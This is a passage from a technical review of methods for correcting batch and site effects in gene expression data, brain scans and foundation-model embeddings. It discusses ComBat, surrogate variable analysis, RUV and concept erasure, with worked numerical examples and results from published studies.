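Suppose a site's shifts average 0.5 across features with a variance of 0.2, the noise has a variance of 1, and one feature has an observed shift of 1.5. With five scans, w is 0.5 and ComBat subtracts 1.0. With 100 scans, w is 0.95 and it subtracts 1.45. The average of five scans has an error variance of 1/5 = 0.2, the same as the variance of the real shifts, so about half of that feature's excess over 0.5 is probably noise. Subtracting the full 1.5 would add that noise to every scan from the site. If the assumptions hold, shrinkage halves the error variance with five scans, from 0.2 to 0.1, and makes almost no difference with 100.

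Johnson, Li and Rabinovic introduced ComBat in 2007 for this situation. According to Boston University's *‘Combatting’ Batch Effects When Combining Batches of Gene Expression Microarray Data*, earlier methods often needed more than 25 samples per batch, and most microarray studies were much smaller. *AutoComBat* (2022), which uses features computed from MRI scans, gives a minimum of five samples per batch. It also states that the shrinkage assumes a batch affects the features in similar ways. The numbers in an embedding may not meet that assumption, but an auditor can check by plotting the raw estimates of γ and δ against the distributions ComBat fitted to them.

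ComBat soon did well in comparisons. *Removing Batch Effects in Analysis of Expression Microarray Data* (Chen, Grennan and colleagues, 2011) compared six correction programs, and ComBat came first on most measures. *Combining location-and-scale batch effect adjustment with data cleaning by latent factor adjustment* (Hornung, Boulesteix and Causeur, 2015) compared several methods on 14 molecular data sets. One score measured how far the mix of batches among each sample's ten nearest neighbours departed from the mix expected without batch effects, so 0 is ideal. It averaged 0.28 without correction, 0.16 after centring and 0.10 after ComBat.

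However, better mixing hardly made the biological findings more reproducible. Hornung and colleagues listed the 5% of features that differed most between the labels and compared this list with a similar one from a batch they had left out. The two lists shared 10.5% of their features without correction, 10.9% after centring and 11.0% after ComBat.

Rescaling the spread can also do harm when hospitals differ in spread for medical reasons. In the noise-free example, the standard deviation is 0.5 at a hospital where half the patients are ill and 0.3 at one where a tenth are ill. If a correction divides by these without protecting the label, the gap between diseased and healthy becomes 2 at the first hospital and 3.3 at the second. Zhang, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) added a version of ComBat that adjusts only the averages, in *Alternative empirical Bayes models for adjusting for batch effects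 in genomic studies*. They suggest it for tasks such as combining laboratory experiments, which vary little, with patient samples, which vary a lot.

### From gene expression to brain scans

Fortin, Parker and colleagues (2017) brought ComBat to brain imaging in *Harmonization of multi-site diffusion tensor imaging data*. Diffusion imaging measures how water moves through brain tissue. The researchers used scans of 105 healthy people aged 8 to 19 from each of two scanners, matched on age, sex, ethnicity and handedness. One measurement, how strongly the water moves in a single direction, differed between the scanners at 69,475 of 69,693 points in the white matter. Rescaling each site's images as a whole left regional differences, much as normalisation had left gene-specific differences in the bladder samples.

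After ComBat, none of the points differed significantly. This is weak evidence of success, because ComBat equalises the averages that the test compares. The results for age are more informative. ComBat led to more points associated with age than any other method tried. That would be surprising if it had erased real differences between people, though some of the associations could be false.

The 2018 study compared centring with and without protected covariates, and ComBat, on the thickness of 98 brain regions. One data set, EMBARC, covered 187 patients with depression at four sites. The other, VDLC, covered 236 older people, most of them with depression, on seven scanners. A nonlinear classifier then tried to identify the site or scanner:

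| Correction | Site identified (EMBARC) | Scanner identified (VDLC) | Variation in thickness explained by age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 67.7% | 23% |
| Centring | 40.5% | 43.4% | 26% |
| Centring, covariates protected | 38.7% | 44.4% | 33% |
| ComBat, covariates protected | 36.3% | 41.0% | 33% |

Age and site were correlated, so centring without protection removed part of the effect of age, just as it removed part of the disease effect in the example. Predictions of age were worse from the centred data than from the raw data. Protecting the covariates solved this, and ComBat was the only method that also made the spread of values equal across sites.

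After ComBat, the classifier did no better than chance (36.9%) in EMBARC. Some trace of the scanner may have remained in VDLC, since always naming the most-used scanner would be right 33% of the time. But the share of people with depression ranged from 13% to 100% across those scanners, so the classifier may have picked up differences between patients.

Correction is not always worthwhile. *Validation of cross-sectional and longitudinal ComBat harmonization methods for magnetic resonance imaging* (2022) tested ComBat on people who had each been scanned on more than one scanner, so that differences between people could not be mistaken for scanner effects. It strongly recommends correcting diffusion scans. For structural scans taken with uniform settings on machines from one manufacturer, it calls correction optional and in some cases best avoided.

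### New patients and new hospitals

Those studies corrected a finished collection of scans. For a predictive model, the developer has to estimate the correction from the training data alone and then apply it unchanged to the test data. In *Efficacy of MRI data harmonization in the age of machine learning*, Marzi and Barucci (2024) point out that running ComBat on the whole collection before splitting it causes leakage, because the test scans influence the training features. They demonstrated this when predicting age from the brain scans of 1,740 healthy people at 36 sites. To prevent it, they made ComBat a step in the training pipeline, which refits it on each training set.

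Zhang and colleagues explain that when ComBat corrects the whole collection together, adding a batch changes the corrected values of all the earlier samples, so a diagnostic test built on the old values may need rebuilding. Their reference-batch version keeps the training set fixed and adjusts every later batch to match the training set's averages and spreads.

The label is harder to deal with, because the regression used patients' diagnoses to estimate that A's scanner adds 2. A developer can estimate this shift from Hospital A's past patients, whose diagnoses are known, and subtract it from a new patient's scan without knowing that patient's diagnosis. This works only if the correction doesn't also rescale the spread. If it does, the corrected scan depends on the diagnosis that the model is supposed to predict. Suppose A's scanner also doubles the random variation (δ = 2), and a new patient's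 scan reads 3. ComBat's formula gives (3 − 1 − 2) / 2 + 1 = 1 if the patient is entered as diseased, and (3 − 2) / 2 = 0.5 if the patient is entered as healthy.

The neuroimaging blog Brainder, which in September 2026 released functions for fitting and applying ComBat separately, therefore advises protecting the effects of age and sex but never the effect of the outcome. Hornung and colleagues also leave the label out. Besides the missing diagnoses, they mention the risk that a correction using the labels will exaggerate the difference between the labelled groups. But leaving the label out removes some of the disease effect, as centring does. With V = 0.6, the developer must choose between a correction that removes about a third of that effect and one that needs a diagnosis the new patient does not have. Adjusting the averages alone avoids this choice, but only at hospitals that supplied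 labelled training data.

There is no estimate of γ or δ for a hospital absent from the training data. Brainder's functions cannot handle such a site, so developers cannot use them when testing a model on held-out hospitals. Hornung and colleagues describe a workaround they call addon adjustment. It keeps each feature's overall level and spread from the training data, and uses a group of unlabelled scans from the new site to estimate only that site's shift and scale.

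Without labels, that estimate combines the scanner's effect with differences between patients. If a new hospital's scans average 2.5 in the example, the scanner may add 2 with half the patients ill, or 1.6 with 90% ill. The method also needs several scans, because centring a single scan on its own average sets every feature to 0, whoever the patient is.

Addon adjustment can work well when the new batch has a similar mix of patients. Hornung and colleagues tried to predict restricted growth in the womb from molecular measurements of 67 placentas, which came in batches of 20 and 47. The share with restricted growth was 45% in one batch and 38% in the other, so V was only about 0.06 and centring did almost no harm. A model trained on the larger batch without correction did no better than guessing on the smaller one. Centring and ComBat both improved predictions, whichever batch the model was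 trained on. Dividing by each batch's own spread, without ComBat's shrinkage, made predictions much worse when the model was trained on the smaller batch. Hornung and colleagues present this as an illustration, and one data set is not enough to show which method is best.

A clinic that receives one scan from an unknown scanner needs a tool like *Neuroharmony* (Garcia Dias, Scarpazza and colleagues, 2020), which corrects brain volumes from scanners that were not in its training data. With no other patients from the same scanner for comparison, any such tool has to infer the scanner's effect from the scan itself, and can wrongly attribute unusual features of the patient's brain to the scanner.

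### ComBat on brain-scan embeddings

Tao and colleagues tested whether ComBat works on the embeddings of the brain models BrainLM and SwiFT. The confounding problem they found with two ADHD-200 sites, described earlier, also appeared when they repeated the experiment on FBIRN, a schizophrenia collection from seven sites, and ABIDE I, an autism collection from 17. When each of two sites contributed only one diagnosis, accuracy was between 97% and 100% for both models in all three collections. Removing the effects of age and sex from the embeddings barely changed the clustering by site.

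For comparison, they ran the same tests on a traditional set of features, the correlations between activity in different brain regions. The table gives accuracy before and after ComBat. The linear classifier is linear discriminant analysis, and the nonlinear one is a support vector machine.

| Collection | Features | Site, linear | Site, nonlinear | Diagnosis, linear | Diagnosis, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
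| ADHD-200 | BrainLM | 94% → 29% | 90% → 64% | 67% → 66% | 68% → 68% |
| ADHD-200 | SwiFT | 89% → 25% | 85% → 52% | 71% → 61% | 68% → 66% |
| ADHD-200 | Correlations | 70% → 21% | 69% → 35% | 66% → 64% | 65% → 62% |
| FBIRN | BrainLM | 57% → 15% | 51% → 54% | 48% → 63% | 57% → 57% |
| FBIRN | SwiFT | 49% → 13% | 44% → 22% | 65% → 65% | 70% → 68% |
| FBIRN | Correlations | 32% → 10% | 34% → 21% | 72% → 72% | 71% → 70% |
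| ABIDE I | BrainLM | 71% → 19% | 61% → 67% | 53% → 53% | 51% → 53% |
| ABIDE I | SwiFT | 88% → 14% | 84% → 37% | 48% → 53% | 49% → 53% |
| ABIDE I | Correlations | 61% → 14% | 66% → 34% | 65% → 63% | 62% → 61% |

ComBat removed the site trace that the linear classifier could detect. After the correction, that classifier's accuracy on ADHD-200 was 29%, about what it would get by always naming the largest site, which supplied 28% of the participants. The nonlinear classifier still identified the site from the corrected BrainLM embeddings 64% of the time. On FBIRN and ABIDE I, the nonlinear classifier did slightly better on those embeddings after the correction than before. The traditional features had weaker site traces before the correction, and ComBat removed more of them.

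Tao and colleagues conclude that ComBat left diagnosis prediction essentially unaffected. On ADHD-200, the classifiers were only slightly more accurate before correction than always answering "healthy", which would be right for 64% of participants. Two of the dataset's nine sites, Pitt and WashU, have no patients, and V between site and diagnosis is 0.42. A rule that predicts the more common diagnosis at each person's site would be right 67% of the time, about as often as the classifiers were before correction. The linear classifier's fall from 71% to 61% on SwiFT's embeddings could therefore mean that ComBat removed a shortcut, signs of ADHD, or both.

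FBIRN is a fairer test because its sites have nearly equal shares of patients. Diagnosis accuracy there changed by no more than about two points for SwiFT and for the traditional features, while the site trace shrank. This agrees with the example, in which centring does not harm balanced data. The 14-point gain for BrainLM's linear classifier may be partly chance, since the collection has only 321 participants. On ABIDE I, the embeddings predicted autism hardly better than guessing, with or without ComBat. In the pathology experiments of Carretero and colleagues, ComBat lowered most scores. Neither result gives much reason to expect ComBat to improve predictions.

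Tao and colleagues also used the embeddings to predict the strength of slow activity in each brain region and the correlations between regions. On ADHD-200, BrainLM's embeddings explained 28.5% of the variation in regional activity before ComBat and 11.5% afterwards. For the correlations, the figure fell from 17.9% to 0.4%. They attribute the high initial figures mainly to site, because an embedding that carries a site trace predicts a brain measure that carries the same trace, even among people whose brains have nothing in common. This is plausible, but the figures would also drop if the sites' participants really differed, or if the correction removed information about the brain.

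### Why matching averages and spreads leaves traces

ComBat adjusts one feature at a time, so it can miss differences between sites in how features vary together. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, each of which is +1 or −1 equally often at both hospitals. At hospital A the two numbers always have the same sign, and at hospital B they always have opposite signs. Both numbers have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at each hospital, so ComBat has nothing to correct. But their product is always +1 at A and −1 at B, so a classifier that can multiply them can identify the hospital every time.

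Linear discriminant analysis cannot use this pattern, because it looks for a weighted sum whose average differs between the sites. If every number has the same average at each site, so does every weighted sum. A linear site classifier will therefore almost certainly fail after ComBat, whether or not a trace of the site remains. The drop from 94% to 29% is thus weak evidence of what a more flexible disease model could still detect. An auditor should test corrected data with a nonlinear classifier, preferably of the same type as the disease model.

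In the cortical thickness data, the nonlinear classifier also fell to chance. Those data, 98 simple measurements from 187 people, may have contained fewer complex patterns or too few examples to learn them from. A foundation model combines its inputs in many nonlinear ways, so a simple shift in the image caused by the scanner can become a more complex pattern in the embedding.

Gene expression data can have the same problem. Hornung and colleagues plotted the first two principal components of samples from 20 people with alcoholism and 19 healthy people, measured in two batches. ComBat brought the centres of the two batches together, but the clouds of points kept their different shapes. The distribution of a single feature can also differ in shape between batches, for example when it has a long tail of high values in only one of them. Zhang and colleagues provide tests that compare skewness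 (how lopsided a distribution is) and kurtosis (how heavy its tails are) between batches.

Some methods correct more than averages and spreads. CovBat, an extension of ComBat, also adjusts for differences in how features vary together. Hornung and colleagues' FAbatch estimates patterns of correlated variation within each recorded batch and subtracts them. On their 14 data sets, it mixed the batches about as well as ComBat (0.10 on the separation score), but only 9.4% of the features most associated with the label reappeared in the batch left out, compared with 10.5% without correction. FAbatch did worst where the batch effects were mild or one batch was very unlike the others, and Hornung and colleagues think it removed part of the biological signal in those cases.

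## Correcting for sources of variation nobody recorded

The processing date and laboratory are only proxies for whatever changed a measurement, such as ozone, room temperature or reagent quality. If a laboratory opened a new bottle of reagent at noon, subtracting each day's average would leave the difference between morning and afternoon in the data. Similarly, correcting by hospital would not have removed the difference between the X-ray machines in Mount Sinai's two departments.

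In the bladder cancer data, 51% of genes were associated with the processing date, but 92% were associated with the leading principal components. Unrecorded batch effects could explain much of that gap, but not all of it, because the components are computed from the same genes and also reflect the disease. Genomics has two families of methods for estimating such effects from the measurements. Both rely on the fact that a technical disturbance usually shifts many features together.

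### Surrogate variable analysis

Leek and Storey (2007), in *Capturing Heterogeneity in Gene Expression Studies by Surrogate Variable Analysis*, describe each feature as

feature = baseline + d × label + c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + … + noise

Each h is a hidden factor with one value per sample, and each c is a loading, which gives the factor's effect on that feature. Surrogate variable analysis (SVA) estimates the hidden factors in five steps:

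1. Fit each feature to the label alone and keep the residuals, the part that the label does not explain.
2. Decompose the residuals into patterns across samples, starting with the one that accounts for the most variation, as in principal component analysis.
3. Decide how many patterns are real. Shuffling each feature's residuals among the samples destroys any shared pattern, so a real one should explain more variation than its counterpart in the shuffled data.
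4. Find the features that follow each real pattern, go back to their original values and extract the pattern again. The result is a surrogate variable.
5. Include the surrogate variables as covariates when testing features against the label, with a separate coefficient for every feature.

The fourth step matters when a hidden factor is confounded with the label. Suppose nobody had recorded the hospital in the two-hospital example, and let h be 1 for hospital A and −1 for hospital B. Then h averages 0.6 among diseased patients and −0.6 among healthy ones. Removing the label's effect means subtracting these averages, which leaves 0.4 for A's diseased patients, 1.6 for A's healthy ones, −1.6 for B's diseased patients and −0.4 for B's healthy ones. These values are uncorrelated with the label, so adding them as a covariate cannot change the estimated effect of the disease. In the earlier example,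 where the disease adds 1 and the scanner adds 2, the estimate would stay at 2.2 but look more precise.

Features affected by the scanner but not the disease have the same value for all of A's patients in the original data. Rebuilding the pattern from those features restores its values of 1 and −1, and the estimated disease effect becomes 1. Parker and colleagues use a later version of SVA that weights each feature by the estimated probability that hidden factors affect it and the label does not. When V is 1, the residual pattern is zero for every patient, so SVA cannot detect it.

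Leek and Storey simulated 1,000 studies with 20 samples each, in which a hidden factor affected 300 of 1,000 genes and had an average correlation of 0.50 with disease. Surrogate variable analysis (SVA) found exactly one surrogate variable in 94.5% of the studies, and the average correlation between the estimated and true factors was 0.94. Two simpler methods, which used principal components of the whole data set or of the residuals, sometimes caused more bias than no correction. The simulated data followed the model that SVA assumes, so real data are a harder test.

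One such test used kidney samples from 133 patients, some from the outer part of the organ and some from the inner part. Leek and Storey looked for genes whose activity changes with age and withheld the tissue type from SVA. SVA still recovered it, as the main surrogate variable had a correlation of 0.86 with tissue type. Adjusting for this variable raised the number of age-related genes found from 422 to about 550, while adjusting for the recorded tissue type raised it to 795.

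### When the hidden cause is biology

SVA removes any widespread pattern that the analyst has not protected, so it can remove biological differences, such as tissue type, along with technical artefacts. In a cross between two strains of yeast, a few places in the genome each influence hundreds or thousands of genes. Leek and Storey ran SVA on the 112 offspring without their genetic data, and the correction eliminated most of these influences. Anyone studying them would have lost the result. The correction did help with a different question, since the number of genes linked to nearby DNA variants rose from 1,604 to 1,894.

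Jaffe, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Practical impacts of genomic data “cleaning” on biological discovery*, applied SVA to data from stem cells developing into different tissues, protecting only the effect of the treatment. Before the correction, a gene on the Y chromosome was over 256 times as active in male cell lines as in female ones. The correction removed this difference unless they also protected the effect of sex. SVA also hid that several cell lines had failed to switch on a gene that the treatment normally activates, because the analysis protected only each treatment's average effect.

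A developer who cleans medical images this way while protecting only the diagnosis could similarly remove signs of an undescribed subtype of the disease. Protecting everything known to matter helps preserve signals of sex and age, but not of the unknown subtype.

### Why the data need an extra assumption

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2015), in *Confounder Adjustment in Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, show what SVA and its relatives have to assume. For one hidden factor, the observed difference between labels in each feature is

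observed difference = true effect + c × α

where α is how much the hidden factor differs between the labels. The residuals reveal c, but they contain no information about α. In this example with five features, three values of α leave very different true effects:

| Feature | c | Observed difference | True effect if α = 0 | True effect if α = 2 | True effect if α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −3 |
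| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | −6 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 | −9 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −3 | −9 |

All three columns fit the data perfectly. An analyst can choose among them by assuming that the label leaves at least half of the features unchanged, which here is true only if α = 2. The alternative is to know in advance that a particular feature does not respond to the label. If that is feature 1, α must again be 2. But an analyst who wrongly trusts feature 4 will conclude that α is 5, erase a real effect of 3 and create false effects in features 1 to 3.

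Wang and colleagues prove that if the assumption holds, the hidden factors are strong, and there are very many samples and features, the estimates become as precise as if someone had recorded the factors. In the terms used earlier, n cases are then worth n × (1 − V²) balanced ones. The kidney study, with 133 patients, shows that a real data set can fall well short of this ideal.

### Removing unwanted variation with negative controls

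RUV ("remove unwanted variation") methods use negative controls instead of searching the data for unaffected features. The analyst chooses genes that the label should not influence and decomposes only their readings. Any pattern these genes share should be technical. The analyst then estimates how strongly each pattern affects the other genes, and either includes the pattern as a covariate or subtracts its effect.

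Risso, Ngai and colleagues (2014), in *Normalization of RNA-seq data using factor analysis of control genes or samples*, give two conditions for a trustworthy control. The label must not affect it, and technical conditions must affect it in the same way as they affect the genes of interest. They examined a standard set of 92 synthetic RNA molecules in two experiments. A laboratory adds these molecules to each sample in a known amount, and they play no part in the biology. The molecules' share of the readings varied widely between preparations of the same material. It was also consistently higher in treated zebrafish than in untreated ones, and higher in one of two human reference samples than in the other, so the molecules failed the first condition even though they were designed as controls.

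Another option is to measure the same sample under different conditions. Subtracting one reading from the other cancels the biology, and decomposing many such differences shows how technical factors affect each gene. *Correcting gene expression data…* (Jacob, Gagnon-Bartsch and Speed, 2015) compared the two approaches on simulated data with 10,000 genes, 100 of them true controls. The technical factors were the measurement platform and RNA quality. The table shows the error in the corrected data, where 0 is a perfect correction. "Wrong controls" means the method used every gene except the true controls.

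| Correction | Technical factors independent of biology | Strongly related to biology | Identical to biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| ComBat, given only the platform | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| RUV, true controls | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| RUV, wrong controls | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| RUV with replicates, true controls | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| RUV with replicates, wrong controls | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

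With wrong controls, RUV did worse than no correction in the independent case, because it removed biological variation as if it were technical. This version of RUV also subtracts the whole technical pattern without using the biological factor as an input, so even true controls did not help when the pattern and the factor were identical. Ten extra samples, each measured twice, were enough to keep the error near 0.3 throughout. The simulation gave every method its ideal settings, which an analyst would have to guess in practice.

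Replicates can correct only for conditions that differ between them. Scanning one slide on two machines doesn't reveal the effect of staining differences, because both images show the same stain. *How data analysis affects power, reproducibility and biological insight of RNA-seq studies* warns that correction with genomic replicates likewise fails when the biological effect and the batch are perfectly confounded. Jacob and colleagues avoided this problem only because their replicates spanned the technical conditions.

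Control genes are hard to choose in real data. Prieto León, De Troyer and colleagues (2025), in *Removal of unwanted variation in pseudobulk analysis of single-cell RNA sequencing data*, point out that there is no agreed way to find them. They compared lupus patients with healthy people using two plausible sets of controls. In one type of immune cell, 127 genes differed between the groups only with the first set, and 112 only with the second. With either set, they found 86 of the 100 genes that earlier lupus research had identified, so the strong signals appeared both times, while many weaker ones depended on the choice of controls.

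*Removing unwanted variation from large-scale RNA sequencing data with PRPS* takes the pragmatic view that any set of genes is acceptable if it improves various measures of correction. This is workable, but the result is only as good as those measures, and several popular ones also score a correction higher when it removes biological variation.

### Reference materials in every batch

*Correcting batch effects in large-scale multiomics studies…* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested seven corrections on cells from two parents and their identical twin daughters. Laboratories had measured RNA, proteins and small molecules in these cells in many batches. One twin's cells served as the reference. Models trained on nine batches then predicted the sex and age of the other three donors in six later batches.

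When every batch contained all three donors, correction made no difference to the predictions. When each donor had five separate batches, centring and ComBat did no better than leaving the data uncorrected, and sometimes did worse. SVA, RUV with replicates and division by the reference reading all worked well.

SVA's success is surprising because each batch contained cells from only one donor (V = 1 between donor and batch). But each donor's five batches still differed from one another after SVA had removed the donor's effect. If laboratories distort measurements in similar ways, SVA can use those differences to identify the patterns to remove. Two hospitals with one scanner each and one label each would not provide such differences. The task was also easy because the training and test batches contained cells from the same three people.

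### Frozen surrogate variable analysis

Parker and colleagues developed a frozen version of surrogate variable analysis (SVA) for clinics, where undiagnosed patients arrive one at a time. It keeps the feature weights and loadings from the training data. To correct a new sample, it adds the sample to the training set, estimates the sample's hidden factors using the stored weights, and subtracts their effects using the stored loadings. It adds samples one at a time because the similarity among many new samples would dominate the decomposition.

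Suppose a hidden factor has loadings of 2, 1 and 1 on three features that do not respond to the disease, and 3 on a fourth feature that does. In a new scan, the first three features are 4, 2 and 2 units above their training averages. The factor's value for that scan must be 2, so the correction subtracts 3 × 2 = 6 from the fourth feature. This works without the diagnosis and without the other scans from the same machine that ComBat requires.

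Parker and colleagues tested it on nine gene expression studies, training on a random half of each and predicting the other half. Accuracy improved significantly in five, by 1 to 7 percentage points, and the other four results were inconclusive. In simulations, the benefit dropped off once the correlation between batch and label exceeded 0.85.

The random split makes these tests easier than clinical use, because both halves came from the same study. The method assumes that the new sample's hidden factors already occur in the training data and affect the same features by the same amounts. A scanner that distorts images in a new way violates that assumption, and correcting with the stored loadings may then add error instead of removing it.

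### What embeddings lack

SVA and RUV need only a table with one row per sample, so an auditor can apply them unchanged to embeddings. Removing the label's effect, decomposing the residuals and shuffling them work the same way whether each column is a gene or an embedding dimension. But both methods are linear, like ComBat, and can leave traces of unwanted variation that a nonlinear classifier detects.

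Trustworthy negative controls are much harder to find in embeddings than among genes. Biologists can argue from a gene's function that a disease should not affect it, but nobody can make that argument about the 412th number in an embedding, which may vary with the scanner, the tissue and the disease together. The assumption that most features are unrelated to the label is doubtful for the same reason. An auditor can check it by comparing diseased and healthy patients scanned on a single device, and the assumption is false if well over half of the numbers differ.

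The negative control can come from the image instead. In 2016 Fortin and colleagues adapted SVA and RUV to brain MRI in a method called RAVEL. They used the fluid around and inside the brain as the negative control, a choice with a medical justification. They decomposed the fluid's brightness across more than 900 people and removed the resulting patterns from the rest of the brain. The average brightness of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, then separated people with mild cognitive impairment from healthy people with an AUROC of 0.67, a modest gain over the 0.63 and 0.59 from two standard brightness adjustments.

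For embeddings, the equivalent control would be the foundation model's output for an empty part of the image. This control could fail to meet Risso and colleagues' conditions. Blank glass on a pathology slide carries the scanner's colours but little of the stain, so it would miss much of what differs between laboratories. The border of an X-ray would fail the first condition if it contained one of the "portable" markers mentioned earlier. A network may also respond to a scanner differently when there is tissue in the image.

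### Scanning the same thing twice

Replicates carry over better because they work without anyone knowing what each number in an embedding means. If a laboratory scans the same slides on two machines, the difference between each pair of embeddings comes from the scanning. Decomposing those differences gives the directions to remove. The SCORPION collection, released in 2025, contains 480 tissue samples, each scanned on five machines, but another hospital would still need pairs that include its own scanner.

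In 2019 Yamashita and colleagues used brain scans of nine healthy people who had visited 12 sites to separate the effects of the scanners from differences between the sites' participants. Both were at least as large as the differences associated with psychiatric disorders. Subtracting only the scanners' effects reduced the bias from scanners by 29%. Most of that bias remained, but unlike centring, the correction did not treat real differences between participants as errors.

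Phantoms are easier to transport, but they have to respond to a scanner as the body does. In 2015 Mackin and colleagues compared 17 CT scans of a phantom, taken on machines from four manufacturers, with scans of lung tumours from 20 patients. For some texture features, scanners varied about as much as patients did. The variation between scanners also depended on which of the phantom's ten materials they measured. A correction estimated from rubber or wood may therefore be wrong for a tumour. It may be even less accurate for a foundation model's embeddings, because these models learn from images of people.

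### Inferring hidden groups from a model's errors

A model's own mistakes are a source of information with no close equivalent in SVA or RUV. Suppose nobody recorded the hospital in the original 200 scans, and a first model relies on it anyway. Its 40 errors are A's 20 healthy patients and B's 20 diseased ones. Counting each of those scans four times when training a second model gives 80 of each label at each hospital, so V falls to 0 without anyone having identified the hospitals.

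Liu and colleagues published a method of this kind, Just Train Twice, in 2021. One test used pictures of water birds and land birds, where 95% of the water birds in the training data appeared against water. Ordinary training gave 72.6% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. Training again with extra weight on the first model's errors raised this to 86.7%, compared with 91.4% for a method that used a record of every background. However, Liu and colleagues still needed recorded backgrounds in a smaller validation set to choose settings such as the amount of extra weight. A developer with no record of the hidden groups would have to choose these settings without that check.

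An auditor also cannot tell from the errors alone whether the first model relied on a shortcut or on a real but imperfect sign of disease. If it had used the shadow from the earlier example, its errors would be the 25 diseased patients without a shadow and the 25 healthy ones with it. Counting those patients three times would make the shadow equally common in both groups, so it would no longer help the second model tell them apart. Mislabelled scans also cause trouble, because a good first model's correct predictions are counted as errors and those scans then get extra weight in the second model's training. An auditor should therefore look at the misclassified scans and their file headers before reweighting. A shared machine or an inverted colour scale would point to a shortcut, whereas a group of early, faint tumours would not.

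## Removing site information inside the model

Genomic corrections work on tables of measurements. *Sources of Batch Effects in Histopathology* says this limits their direct use on tissue images. Embeddings do form such a table, but machine learning researchers have also developed their own corrections. Some adjust finished embeddings, and others change the model that produces them.

### Erasing the site with a linear formula

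Concept erasure changes embeddings so that a classifier can no longer predict a chosen attribute, such as the hospital, from them. An early method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict the hospital and removes the direction in the embedding that the classifier used. It then repeats both steps, because a new classifier can often still predict the hospital from what is left.

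*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, replaced this search with a formula. It rests on a proof that no linear classifier can predict the hospital better than a constant guess if and only if every hospital has the same average embedding. A linear score averaged over a hospital's scans equals the score of that hospital's average embedding, so equal average embeddings give every hospital the same average score. Under the usual training losses, varying the scores around that shared average does no better than giving every scan the average.

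The proof covers those losses but not accuracy. For example, a feature could take the values −1, −1 and 2 in three scans from hospital A, and 1, 1 and −2 in three scans from hospital B. Both averages are 0, but labeling negative values "A" and positive values "B" is right for four of the six scans.

Centring also makes the averages equal, but it requires the hospital of every scan. LEACE needs that only for the scans used to fit it, and then applies one formula to every embedding x:

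corrected x = x − W⁺PW(x − average x)

W rescales the embeddings so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. P keeps only the directions in which the hospitals' averages differ, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. This formula changes the embeddings less than any other linear formula that equalises the averages, measured by the average squared change.

For example, suppose hospitals A and B each supply half the scans, and each scan's embedding has two numbers. The second number is cell density, which is unrelated to the hospital. The first is that density plus 1 at A or minus 1 at B. Only the first number's average differs between the hospitals, but deleting it would also delete its information on density. LEACE instead replaces it with the best linear estimate from the second number. A scan from A with the values (4, 3) and a scan from B with the values (2, 3) both become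 (3, 3).

LEACE also removes far fewer dimensions than INLP. In an experiment on erasing each word's part of speech (18 categories) from BERT, a language model, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

Like ComBat, LEACE can leave patterns that a nonlinear classifier detects. Its guarantee covers only the scans used to fit it. The error on new scans grows with the ratio of dimensions to scans, so a few hundred scans are not many for a 768-dimensional embedding. LEACE helps with a new hospital only if that hospital differs from the others in directions that LEACE has already removed.

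### Text embeddings that group by source

Text embeddings have a similar problem. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) grouped senators' tweets and summaries of congressional bills by similarity, and some groups were mostly tweets while others were mostly bill summaries. The source of a text acts as the batch, and its subject is what the researcher wants to study. They applied LEACE to the embeddings to remove information about the source.

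They tested ten embedding models. In one test, an algorithm sorted newspaper articles, bill summaries and executive orders into 21 clusters, which they compared with 21 known policy topics. For every model, erasing information about the source raised the share of texts that matched their cluster's main topic. With GIST-small, the share rose from 33% to 48%.

In another test, they used German summaries of Swiss court cases to search for the French versions, and the reverse. The model E5-base ranked the right document first in 18% of searches before they erased language information from the embeddings and in 75% afterwards. MiniLM, a smaller model, improved only from 1% to 3%. Erasure can remove information that interferes with the search, but it can't add the meaning of a French text if the model didn't capture it.

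Across the paired collections, erasure helped more where the first principal component explained more of the variation (a correlation of 0.79). In the German and French summaries, that component separated the two languages almost exactly. An auditor who has plotted the principal components by site may therefore have some idea of how much erasure will help.

Fan and colleagues also checked for damage by applying two of their fitted formulas to unrelated search and similarity tasks, and performance did not fall. But the conditions were favourable because the court had published its summaries in every language. Language and subject were therefore almost independent, like a disease that is equally common at every hospital. Erasing the source did not help with a set of English news articles from dozens of outlets, many of which had supplied only a few articles.

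Erasure can also work without source labels, just as SVA can correct for unrecorded batches. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) reports that three label-free methods each made embeddings more useful on average, even though the source could often still be recovered. A correction can therefore be useful even if it leaves some source information behind.

### When the label goes with the site

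INLP assumes that its site classifier uses only information about the site. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this assumption can fail even when site information alone is enough to identify the site perfectly. Many classifiers learn to maximise the margin, the distance between their decision boundary and the nearest examples. If signs of disease help to separate those examples, the classifier will use them too. INLP then deletes a direction that mixes site and disease. Later rounds cannot undo this damage, and enough of them can delete all the information in the model's representation.

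Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on text classifiers that did not use the unwanted attribute, because its value was the same in all their training examples. A good removal method should not harm such classifiers. In one task, the classifier decided whether one sentence contradicted another, and the unwanted attribute was the presence of words such as "no" and "never". INLP eventually reduced the classifier to guessing unless the attribute and label were uncorrelated.

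Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In an artificial task, the classifier detected number words, and sentence length was the unwanted attribute. When length and label matched in 80% of examples (V = 0.6 if both are evenly split), accuracy began to drop after about seven rounds of INLP. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP, so the correction had made a previously sound classifier depend on the attribute it was supposed to remove.

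An auditor can run the same check on any method for removing site information. A disease model trained on one hospital's scans cannot have learned to compare hospitals, so if its predictions depend on the hospital after the correction, the correction caused that dependence.

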